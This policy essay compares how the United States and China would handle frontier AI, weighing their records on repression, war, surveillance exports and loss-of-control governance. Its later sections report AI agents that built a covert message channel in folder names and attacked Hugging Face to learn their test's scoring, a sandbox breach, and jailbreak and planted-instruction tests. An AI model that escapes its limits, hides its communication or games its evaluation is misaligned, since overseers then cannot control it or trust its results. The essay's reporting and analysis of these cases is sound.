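| Scale | About half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention | More than 100,000 face scans by January 2026 | More than 200,000 cameras in Moscow |
| Legal limits | Few that bind the police or the Party | Constitutional rights, with large gaps for bought data and facial recognition | Rights on paper that courts rarely enforce |
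| Who has stopped a use | National leaders, when local officials go too far | Courts, Congress, the press and state governments, often late | Nobody, in the cases that mattered to the Kremlin |

### Measuring democratic decline

American institutions protect people only while they work, and two well-known measures suggest that these institutions are weakening. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks several thousand experts to rate countries on detailed questions, such as whether the government obeys court rulings it dislikes. Usually at least five experts answer each question for each country, and a statistical model corrects for some experts being harsher than others. The results go into a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1, which covers elections, civil liberties, and the limits that courts and the legislature place on the government.

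In its 2026 report, V-Dem found that the American democracy score fell by about a quarter in 2025, to 0.57. It now classes the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, meaning that elections are still free but other limits on the government are too weak. China scores about 0.04.

Freedom House, an American organisation that has received much of its funding from the US government, uses a simpler method. Its analysts give each country up to four points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, and outside advisers review the scores. In recent editions the United States has scored in the low 80s out of 100, down from the low 90s in the early 2010s, and China has scored 9.

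Both measures depend on judgement, and experts may have become more pessimistic as they read more about democratic decline. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in the previous decade. That is a good reason not to put much weight on small changes, but a weaker reason to dismiss a fall of a quarter in a single year. Neither criticism comes close to explaining the gap between the United States and China.

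### What the record means for ranking and trust

There is good evidence that China's government is more dangerous to the people it governs than the US government is. China has detained a far larger share of a minority than the United States has of its immigrants. It also censors AI models by law, and its citizens cannot stop a policy their leaders care about. In the United States, Anthropic sued the government, won most of its claims in one case and is still free to fight the other. DeepSeek would be very unlikely to be able to do the same in China.

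The gap may still be shrinking. By V-Dem's figures, the United States declined 0.18 points in a year, and the checks that remain work slowly. Nearly two years passed between Snowden's disclosures and the appeals court's ruling. The Anthropic dispute has lasted nine months without a final decision, while developers have released several generations of models. If AI enabled a president to ignore the courts, as Davidson and colleagues fear, a ruling that came two years later might be worthless.

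The American record does not meet the threshold for trusting a government with frontier AI. Meeting it would require limits that prevent harm and do not depend on a leak or on one company's willingness to lose billions. The United States has no such limits on buying personal data in bulk or on analysing it with AI. Congress could pass them, which is a real advantage over China, but it had not done so by the end of 2026.

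## How the major powers treat other countries

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues, against Dario Amodei, that a government that represses its own people may still leave other countries alone. Enver Hoxha's Albania, for example, was one of the most repressive states in Europe but never invaded a neighbour. Democracies can also be aggressors, as Britain and France were when they invaded Egypt in 1956. The camps in Xinjiang are strong evidence of how China's government treats people under its control, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat other countries, such as Brazil.

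How a state treats its own people is harder to separate from how it treats other countries when it wants more territory. China, which claims Taiwan, imposed a security law on Hong Kong in 2020 and jailed many of the city's opposition politicians, so Taiwan's 23 million people have good reason to care how Beijing governs. Autocracies also pursue their critics abroad. Freedom House recorded more than 1,200 physical incidents of this kind between 2014 and 2024, including assaults, abductions and forced returns, and attributed over a fifth of them to China.

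### Do rulers who answer to nobody start more wars?

The usual reply to the objection is that unaccountable rulers face fewer limits on war. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who must fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one, whereas a monarch can go to war for trivial reasons and lose none of his comforts. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits this argument well. Vladimir Putin planned it with a few advisers, and Russian voters had no real chance to punish him.

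The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tests the other half of Kant's argument. American voters could punish the president's party only after eight months, and the war continued after they did. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that even President Trump and Vice President Vance think the war probably contributed to Republican defeats in November's midterm elections. Later that month, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to reject a resolution to restrain the president's use of force. Trump then said he had enough money to continue the war through January, when Democrats take control of Congress, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026).

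AI could weaken this limit further. Kant expected citizens to hesitate before a war because they would suffer its hardships, but in nearly nine months the war had killed 23 Americans and thousands of Iranians. If machines did more of the fighting, American voters would have even less reason to object.

Autocracies also differ from one another. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found that military juntas and dictators who dominate their own governments started more conflicts than democracies did. Civilian party regimes, in which other leaders can remove the ruler, were no more warlike than democracies. China after Mao was such a regime, but it is less clearly one today because Xi Jinping has abolished the presidential term limit and removed many senior generals.

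### Democratic peace research

The best-known finding from decades of political science research on democracy and war is that democracies almost never fight wars against each other. *Triangulating War* (2018) notes that some scholars treat this "democratic peace" almost as a law. But the same research finds that democracies are no less likely than other states to get into conflicts overall.

Both findings can be true, because democracies can fight as often as autocracies do even if they never fight each other. In a hypothetical world of five democracies and eleven autocracies, suppose that no two democracies ever fight, that each democracy has a 2% chance each year of war with each autocracy, and that each pair of autocracies has a 1.2% chance. A democracy can then expect 0.22 wars a year, all against autocracies. An autocracy can also expect 0.22, with 0.10 against democracies and 0.12 against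 other autocracies.

Researchers disagree about why democracies rarely fight each other. Some credit democratic institutions or values, while others credit trade, membership of the same international organisations, or a shared identity. A third group doubts that democracy has much to do with it, because countries with a common enemy rarely fight each other, and democracies had the same enemies for much of the twentieth century.

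If the finding that democracies rarely fight wars with each other holds, an American lead in AI should worry Japan or Germany less than a Chinese lead would. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Iran or Vietnam, which are not democracies. The finding also covers only open war, not cases such as Guatemala in 1954, where the United States covertly helped overthrow an elected government. And it is relevant to other democracies only while the leading power remains one. Trump threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, a democracy and an ally, before ruling out force in January 2026.

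### Uses of force

*Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, by the political scientists Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft, has the fullest count of American military interventions, with almost 400 between 1776 and 2019. According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), 34% were in Latin America and the Caribbean and 23% in East Asia and the Pacific.

These were not 400 wars, because Kushi and Toft also count threats and displays of force. The rules for counting make a large difference. The Military Intervention Project's *MIP Research* notes that the list kept by the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, contains only about 65% of the same cases. The project also covers only the United States, so it can't rank the three powers. A list of major operations gives a rougher comparison:

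| | United States | China | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main attacks on other states since 1979 | Grenada (1983), Panama (1989), Serbia (1999), Iraq (2003), Iran (2025 and 2026), Venezuela (2026) | Vietnam (1979) | Afghanistan (1979, as the Soviet Union), Georgia (2008), Ukraine (2014 and 2022) |
| Territory taken and kept | None | Several reefs in the South China Sea | Crimea and parts of eastern and southern Ukraine |

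Most of the American entries come from the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter Nonzero, which lists attacks that Wright considers violations of the UN Charter. He leaves out the 1991 war to free Kuwait because the Security Council had authorised it. He writes that China has not launched a military assault on a sovereign nation since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

In 1988, Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese sailors in a fight over a reef in the Spratly Islands, and China kept the reef. In 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones on their disputed border, and at least 24 of them died. But the United States has attacked far more countries in this period than China has.

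The number of attacks doesn't show how bad each one was, or why it happened. NATO bombed Serbia to stop the persecution of Albanians in Kosovo, and many Kosovars are still grateful. Russia invaded Ukraine to control it and annexed the parts it could. Russia has attacked fewer countries than the United States, but its invasion of Ukraine began the deadliest war in Europe since 1945. China has used the least military force of the three against other states since 1979.

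### Taiwan and the South China Sea

China puts most of its military pressure on its neighbours and usually stops short of open fighting. It claims Taiwan, has never ruled out taking it by force, and passed a law in 2005 that authorises "non-peaceful means". Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 380 Chinese military flights into its air defence zone in 2020 and about 3,000 in 2024. Chinese forces have also practised surrounding the island, starting with large exercises in August 2022.

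In the South China Sea, China has built military bases on artificial islands and uses its coast guard to drive away other countries' boats. In June 2024 Chinese crews carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that China's broadest claims to the sea had no legal basis, but China ignored the ruling. The United States similarly ignored a 1986 ruling by the International Court of Justice that it had broken the law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there.

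Even if it falls short of war, this pressure weakens the claim that China is no threat to foreigners. The threat depends heavily on where they live. Someone in Manila has more reason to fear China than the United States, while the reverse is true in Caracas.

### Sanctions and hacking

States can also hurt each other without fighting. The United States imposes more sanctions than any other country, helped by the dollar's role in world trade. Its Treasury's sanctions lists grew from 912 people, companies and other targets in 2000 to 9,421 in 2021. Some sanctions, such as those on Russia, punish aggression. Others put pressure on a whole population, and Wright cites a February 2026 New York Times headline that described Cuba as near collapse under an American blockade.

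China's economic punishments are usually narrower. It restricted Australian barley, wine and coal after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid in 2020, and it blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. In 2025 it limited exports of rare earths, which manufacturers use to make magnets.

Both governments have turned economic dependence into a weapon, so a country choosing between American and Chinese AI should expect some risk from either.

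All three powers also break into foreign computers. Besides Stuxnet, which the United States built with Israel, the best-known attacks on physical systems are Russian. Hackers working for Moscow cut off power to more than 200,000 Ukrainians in December 2015. Their NotPetya software, released in Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage.

China has mostly used hacking to steal information, such as the personnel records of about 21 million Americans in a breach discovered in 2015. Since 2023, however, the United States and its allies have found Chinese hackers inside American power, water and transport networks that contain few secrets. China most likely wants to be able to disrupt these networks in a crisis. Outsiders know less about American hacking, partly because Western companies and governments publish most of the reports on such attacks.

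In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to carry out most of the work in a campaign of cyberattacks on about thirty organisations. China rejected the accusation.

### Exports of surveillance technology

Chinese and American companies both sell surveillance tools to governments. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Huawei alone supplied at least 50. Many of the buyers were democracies with ordinary policing needs, so these counts are weak evidence of repression. More troubling, the Wall Street Journal reported that year that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, though Huawei denied it.

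Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, is the worst product documented from a democratic country. It can take over a phone without the owner touching anything. Governments including Saudi Arabia and Mexico bought it, and researchers found it on the phones of journalists and activists. The United States restricted NSO's access to American technology in 2021. Western companies also helped build China's surveillance system, according to a 2025 Associated Press investigation.

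Chinese exporters probably reach more countries, but the buyers do much of the harm, and they can also buy from democracies. Democracies do sometimes punish their exporters after journalists expose an abuse, while China has shown little sign of doing the same.

### AI in recent wars

Armies rarely explain how they use AI, so many of the best-known claims come from unnamed officials, and some come from the enemy. The table separates what governments and companies have confirmed from what others have reported:

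| War | Confirmed | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, and drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts off the pilot | Some Russian drones find and choose their own targets, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| Gaza, since 2023 | Israel uses software called the Gospel to suggest targets, and Microsoft supplied AI services to its military | A system called Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants |
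| Venezuela, 2026 | No official account of AI's role | American forces used Claude in the operation to capture President Nicolás Maduro |
| Iran, 2026 | The United States used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets and weapons | Claude helped to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles |

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers in 2024 for its report on Lavender. Some of them said they spent about 20 seconds checking each target. Israel's military said Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied using AI to decide who was a militant.

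The evidence on Iran is better. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains how Maven works. The system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted communications on one map, and image-recognition software marks possible targets. An officer selects one, and Maven compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time. The officer can then order the strike and watch the result. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

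In Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as they could have without Maven, according to CSIS. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, confirmed the use of AI tools but said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, a pace that makes careful checks harder even with many officers sharing the work.

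Claude's role in the strikes is less certain. Palantir, the company that builds Maven, added Claude to the system in late 2024, so the model was available. The claim that it was used in the strikes comes from press reports, including a Wall Street Journal report that Olson (2026) describes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* The strikes began hours after Trump banned Claude.

On the first day of the war an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American maps did not show that it had become a school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. But Klare also describes a preliminary military finding that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. Both could be true,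 since software using an old map will quickly repeat its errors. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

This speed did not win the war, and by late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war gives some support to people who doubt that better AI brings domination, although Maven is much less capable than the systems they are arguing about.

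America's opponents can use the same models. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that someone linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

### Commercial models in the Chinese military

China has not fought a war since modern AI appeared, so the evidence about its military use of AI consists mainly of procurement requests and research papers. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick, two researchers at Georgetown University, analysed thousands of documents in which the Chinese military asked companies for AI products. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for translation, image comparison and flight-path analysis. Other units wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles,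 for "psychological attack", and for a cyber training range with "intelligent penetration".

These documents show what the military wants, but not whether it received the products or whether they work, and McFaul and Bresnick say that their evidence can't support broad claims about adoption. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that defence companies had won contracts to build AI tools, so some purchases did go ahead. The military seems to favour DeepSeek. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) found it in a dozen military tenders from that year, while Alibaba's Qwen appeared in one.

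Chinese military researchers have also used American models. Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a reprint of another Reuters investigation, covers more than 80 papers and patents. In one, researchers from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use on closed military networks. In another, researchers tested target recognition in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

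The United States has used AI in combat on a far larger scale than China has, but more because it has been fighting wars than because of any Chinese reluctance. China's military is asking for many of the same tools.

### Would a more powerful China stay restrained?

The best argument that China would be a safer superpower than the United States is that it has not fought a major war since 1979. The main problem with this argument is that for most of that time China could not have won a war far from its borders, so it had reason to avoid one even if it wanted to fight.

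Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that China is peaceful by choice and that only weakness restrains it. The chance of China avoiding a major war since 1979 might have been 90% if it is peaceful by choice and 80% if only weakness restrains it. The absence of such a war then raises the probability that China is peaceful by choice only from 50% to 53%.

America's history suggests that power changes behaviour. Half of the US interventions that Kushi and Toft counted took place between 1950 and 2019, or about 2.8 a year, compared with 1.1 a year before 1950. More than a quarter came after the Cold War, a rate of at least 3.5 a year. The United States intervened more often once it was a superpower, and more often still after its main rival collapsed. Better records and a larger number of countries explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

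China's recent behaviour fits the same pattern. It has put more pressure on Taiwan and the Philippines as its navy has grown, and it is most forceful toward its weakest neighbours. But China fought in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962 and against Vietnam in 1979, when it was far poorer than it is now. If weakness alone explained its restraint, it would have avoided those wars and become more warlike as it grew richer.

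After 1945 the United States occupied Japan and western Germany and then let them govern themselves, and it did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer anyone. Nobody has seen China in a comparable position. A cautious person might prefer the country with the known record, but that record includes Vietnam and Iraq, and a decisive strategic advantage would remove the rivals that have limited American power. China would probably become more coercive if it gained such an advantage, but it is much harder to say whether it would be worse for foreigners than the United States.

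### What people in other countries think

Most of the world's people live in neither the United States nor China, and recent surveys show that their opinions of the two countries have shifted sharply. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. More people had a favourable view of China than of the United States in 25 of those countries, and the reverse was true in only six.

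| Country | Favourable view of the US | Favourable view of China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 50% | 11% |
| Philippines | 56% | 40% |
| India | 45% | 23% |
| Canada | 33% | 44% |
| Germany | 27% | 33% |
| Indonesia | 29% | 72% |
| Pakistan | 15% | 90% |

Four of the six countries that prefer the United States are in Asia and have reason to worry about China's power: Japan, India, the Philippines and South Korea. The other two are Israel and Poland.

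In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while the share for China rose from 32% to 46%. Huang, in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability*, attributes the change more to America's decline than to China's appeal. Part of the fall may be temporary because the survey overlapped with the start of the Iran war, although the fall began well before the war.

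The survey matches the record in some ways. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, and 45% said this of China. But across all 36 countries, 39% thought the American government respected its own citizens' freedoms, compared with 26% for the Chinese government. Many people abroad evidently distinguish autocratic states from aggressive ones. Trust in China is also limited. Only 31% in the 20 countries had confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs, compared with 21% for Trump, and Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) reports continuing worries about conflict between China and its neighbours.

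General opinion of a country is only a rough guide to whether people would trust it with AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) measures that trust more directly. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, though it has no company at the frontier, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The survey predates the sharp fall in America's ratings in 2026, so the American lead over China on AI may also have shrunk.

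## Which country is more likely to keep advanced AI under control?

A country's record on repression and war is a poor guide to whether it would keep advanced AI under control. A government that treats its own people and other countries well can still lose control of its AI systems, for example if its companies don't notice that a model behaves differently when nobody is watching, or notice and release it anyway. A repressive government might be more careful, because an AI system that nobody controls could threaten its hold on power.

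Much of the evidence people cite on this question is about misuse, not loss of control. A model that helps a criminal write malware is doing what its user asked, and its owner can still switch it off. A model that breaks out of a test to get a better score is dangerous even if all its users are honest.

### What companies do about safety

Chinese companies publish much less about safety than American ones do. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of the other ten may have tested their models privately. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after China's main AI conference in July, found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research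 priority. Several people at the conference partly blamed American chip restrictions, which leave Chinese laboratories with less compute for testing.

The American record is better but not good. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, graded nine companies in July 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The three that failed were xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French). No company scored above C- on existential safety, the category closest to loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

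Chinese AI companies changed some of their safety practices during 2026. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese safety research firm Concordia AI, reported several steps in September and October. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot limited the help its Kimi model gives with hacking, and ByteDance created a safety department. DeepSeek worked on reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Of these steps, only DeepSeek's is clearly about control. By December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

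### What the tests measure

The best-known comparison of Chinese and American models is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones. In one test, it sent the models openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. In another, the models worked as agents in a simulated environment and came across malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Some agents followed these instructions and sent phishing emails or stole passwords.

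CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes newer tests, in which CAISI wrote 30 malicious hacking requests, tried 30 public jailbreaks, and used whichever worked best on each model. *Security Stress Test* reports a separate attempt by the research group FAR.AI to get past the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model and date of results | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | Openly malicious requests with a jailbreak | Complied with 94%, against 8% for the American models |
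| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | Malicious instructions planted in an agent's task | Followed them 12 times as often as leading American models |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Malicious hacking requests, with and without a jailbreak | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw into an attack | Never refused |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |
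| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | Refused every direct request, but jailbreaks worked at least 98% of the time |

Nearly all of these results concern misuse. The test with planted instructions comes closest to loss of control, because the agent stops serving its owner, but it then serves another person rather than an aim of its own. The 94% figure is therefore evidence that DeepSeek's model was easy to misuse, but not that it was likely to escape anyone's control.

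The results also suggest that the best Chinese safeguards have improved. In July 2026, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, though custom-made attacks succeeded against it sooner than against the American closed models. DeepSeek lagged behind, and a public jailbreak for its previous model worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the Chinese models because CAISI ran their published weights on its own computers but used the leading American models through their companies' services, which can include extra filters. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the real gap in misuse may be larger than the tests suggest. No country has solved this problem. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute said it had found weaknesses in every system it tested, although one model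 took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier.

Fewer tests cover loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and scores loss of control separately from hacking, biological and chemical risks. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. Better refusals are therefore weak evidence that either country's developers are getting better at controlling their models.

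### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest loss of control so far happened at an American company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on 898 problems, 198 of which no model had solved. It had relaxed some safeguards to see how much the models could do, but it intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access. One agent discovered that it could leave messages for the others in the folder names of a shared software store, according to *Even Pulling the Plug Won't Help* in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (2026).

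METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI scored the test. No person had asked the agents to attack anyone, so this was a loss of control rather than misuse.

The damage was small, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) covers a Chinese case, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 was involved in a breach of a sandbox, or sealed test environment. Nobody knows whether Chinese companies have fewer such incidents or just report fewer. They have less compute to run thousands of agents at once, which would make an incident on OpenAI's scale less likely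 for now.

Chinese commentators used the attack to criticise the United States. Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Should Take the Blame for AI Possibly Losing Control?*, argued on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, that America lets the market guide AI and pays too little attention to safety. One attack can't prove that claim, but American rules did not prevent the attack.

### American rules

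The United States has few binding rules on loss of control, and most of them come from states. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and to report serious incidents to the state. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. In late November 2026, Amodei was still asking for federal legislation.

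The rest depends largely on companies' own promises, which they can change. Axios reported that the largest AI companies have weakened important safety commitments even as their models have become more powerful. According to the Future of Life Institute, their safety plans sometimes lack numerical limits, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who can stop a project. If a company discovers that one of its models is dangerous, the decision to stop may therefore fall to executives who have a lot to lose by stopping.

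### Why a party that wants power might restrain AI

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, argued in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the Communist Party has strong reasons to be careful with advanced AI.

Shih argues that the Party's fear of losing power makes it want a way to stop any AI system before it depends on that system. The Party worries that someone abroad, or a rival within its own ranks, could use AI to undermine its authority, or that an AI system could take off and undermine it on its own. Shih points to a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for AI, who said China should not go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes are. Shih expects the Party to put people in government agencies and companies whose job is to apply those brakes. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek can already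 shut down its AI, because every major Chinese internet company has such people.

The more the Chinese Communist Party's leaders care about keeping power, the more reason they have to prevent AI from taking it, whether or not they are kind. Beijing has also turned away some American chips, which suggests it will accept slower progress for the sake of other goals.

Neither the Chinese Communist Party nor American officials want a machine to replace them. The main difference is that China has more power to act on that motive. It could add a test for loss of control to the security assessments it already requires, whereas the United States would first have to create a system of mandatory assessments.

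But controls designed to protect the Party may not respond to the right danger. When Patel asked what would make officials shut down an AI system, Shih gave the example of one that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. Censors would notice that quickly, but they might miss a model that wrote acceptable answers while copying itself to other computers.

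China also has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to figures Thorbecke cites, so monitoring them all would take a lot of skilled people. And Chinese officials can't switch off an open-weight model already running in Brazil or Germany.

The Party's desire for power also gives it a reason to take risks. Patel pointed out that officials responded enthusiastically to DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and Shih agreed that the government would invest heavily in AI. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, argues that China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to raise the country's global standing. If they came to believe that a faster programme would secure their rule, the motive Shih describes could lead them to speed it up.

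### China's rules and plans

Chinese policy gives Shih's argument some support. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research institute that wants countries to halt work on developing superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for signs that China would cooperate. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers.

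The preparations have become more specific:

- In September 2025, China's most influential AI standards body updated its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in it about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.
- In February 2026, a think tank under China's industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.
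- The standards body has considered limits on how independently AI agents can act, and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that it proposed eight new standards for agents.
- In September 2026, the third version of the framework added a warning that AI development may start to accelerate itself.

Very little of this is binding on developers. China revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI safety but created no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The Asia Society found that the authorities were still concerned mainly with politically sensitive content, not with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk, but this doesn't require companies to change what they do.

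China and the United States both have weaker laws on loss of control than their statements suggest. China's binding rules mostly restrict what a model may write, and the American state laws mostly set disclosure requirements for companies.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest Chinese warning appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

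According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning in *Qiushi* the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning clearly concerns loss of control, and it was probably not written only for foreigners, since Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance.

The essay is still weak evidence of a change in policy. Its warning about survival is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids, and autonomous weapons. The essay does not call for slower development. A summary of its proposals, *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), recommends monitoring, early warnings, and emergency plans, but also recommends giving industry room to experiment. It suggests that countries start by cooperating on less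 sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

Other parts of the Chinese system have been less worried. In September the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). (President Trump also denounced efforts to constrain AI that month.) Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which would bring it closer to the kind of development *Qiushi* warned about.

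### Would the warning reach someone who could act?

The power to stop an AI system is useless if the leaders who hold it don't know that anything is wrong. Officials in closed political systems often hide bad news, because their superiors may punish them for it and there is no free press or opposition party to reveal it.

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system for hospitals to report dangerous infections directly to Beijing, partly to prevent local cover-ups. The New York Times later reported that when Covid appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local health officials withheld cases from that system. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who found that a model was deceiving its testers might face similar pressure to keep quiet, especially if the company was a source of local or national pride.

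Shih gave Patel a more mixed picture. He thinks China's top leaders meet experts often and respect them, but interest groups influence which experts they hear. Sometimes the leaders believe the experts and ignore their advice anyway. Shih found in his research that they knew foreign Covid vaccines were better than Chinese ones but sold only the latter, to help domestic companies. He also said dozens of industry ministry officials went to jail for approving bogus semiconductor projects. The think tank that now tests models for loss of control belongs to the same ministry, so a company might find officials there who would approve a dangerous model.

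Americans hide bad news too. In 1986, managers approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger despite engineers' warnings, and it broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. But American warnings are more likely to become public. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack within days, and METR published its own investigation in August. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote a post accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Nanfengchuang reported that the post had 170 million views. Four days after the post, Amodei called for a slowdown.

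But publicity alone doesn't stop a dangerous model. Coxon complained that Anthropic's staff understood the danger and felt they had to race anyway.

To prevent a disaster, someone has to notice the problem, the warning has to reach a person with enough authority, and that person has to stop the system in time. The numbers below are invented, but they show how different strengths could produce the same result:

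| Chance of each step succeeding | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone notices the problem | 50% | 70% |
| The warning reaches a person who can act | 50% | 80% |
| That person stops the system in time | 90% | 40% |
| All three | About 22% | About 22% |

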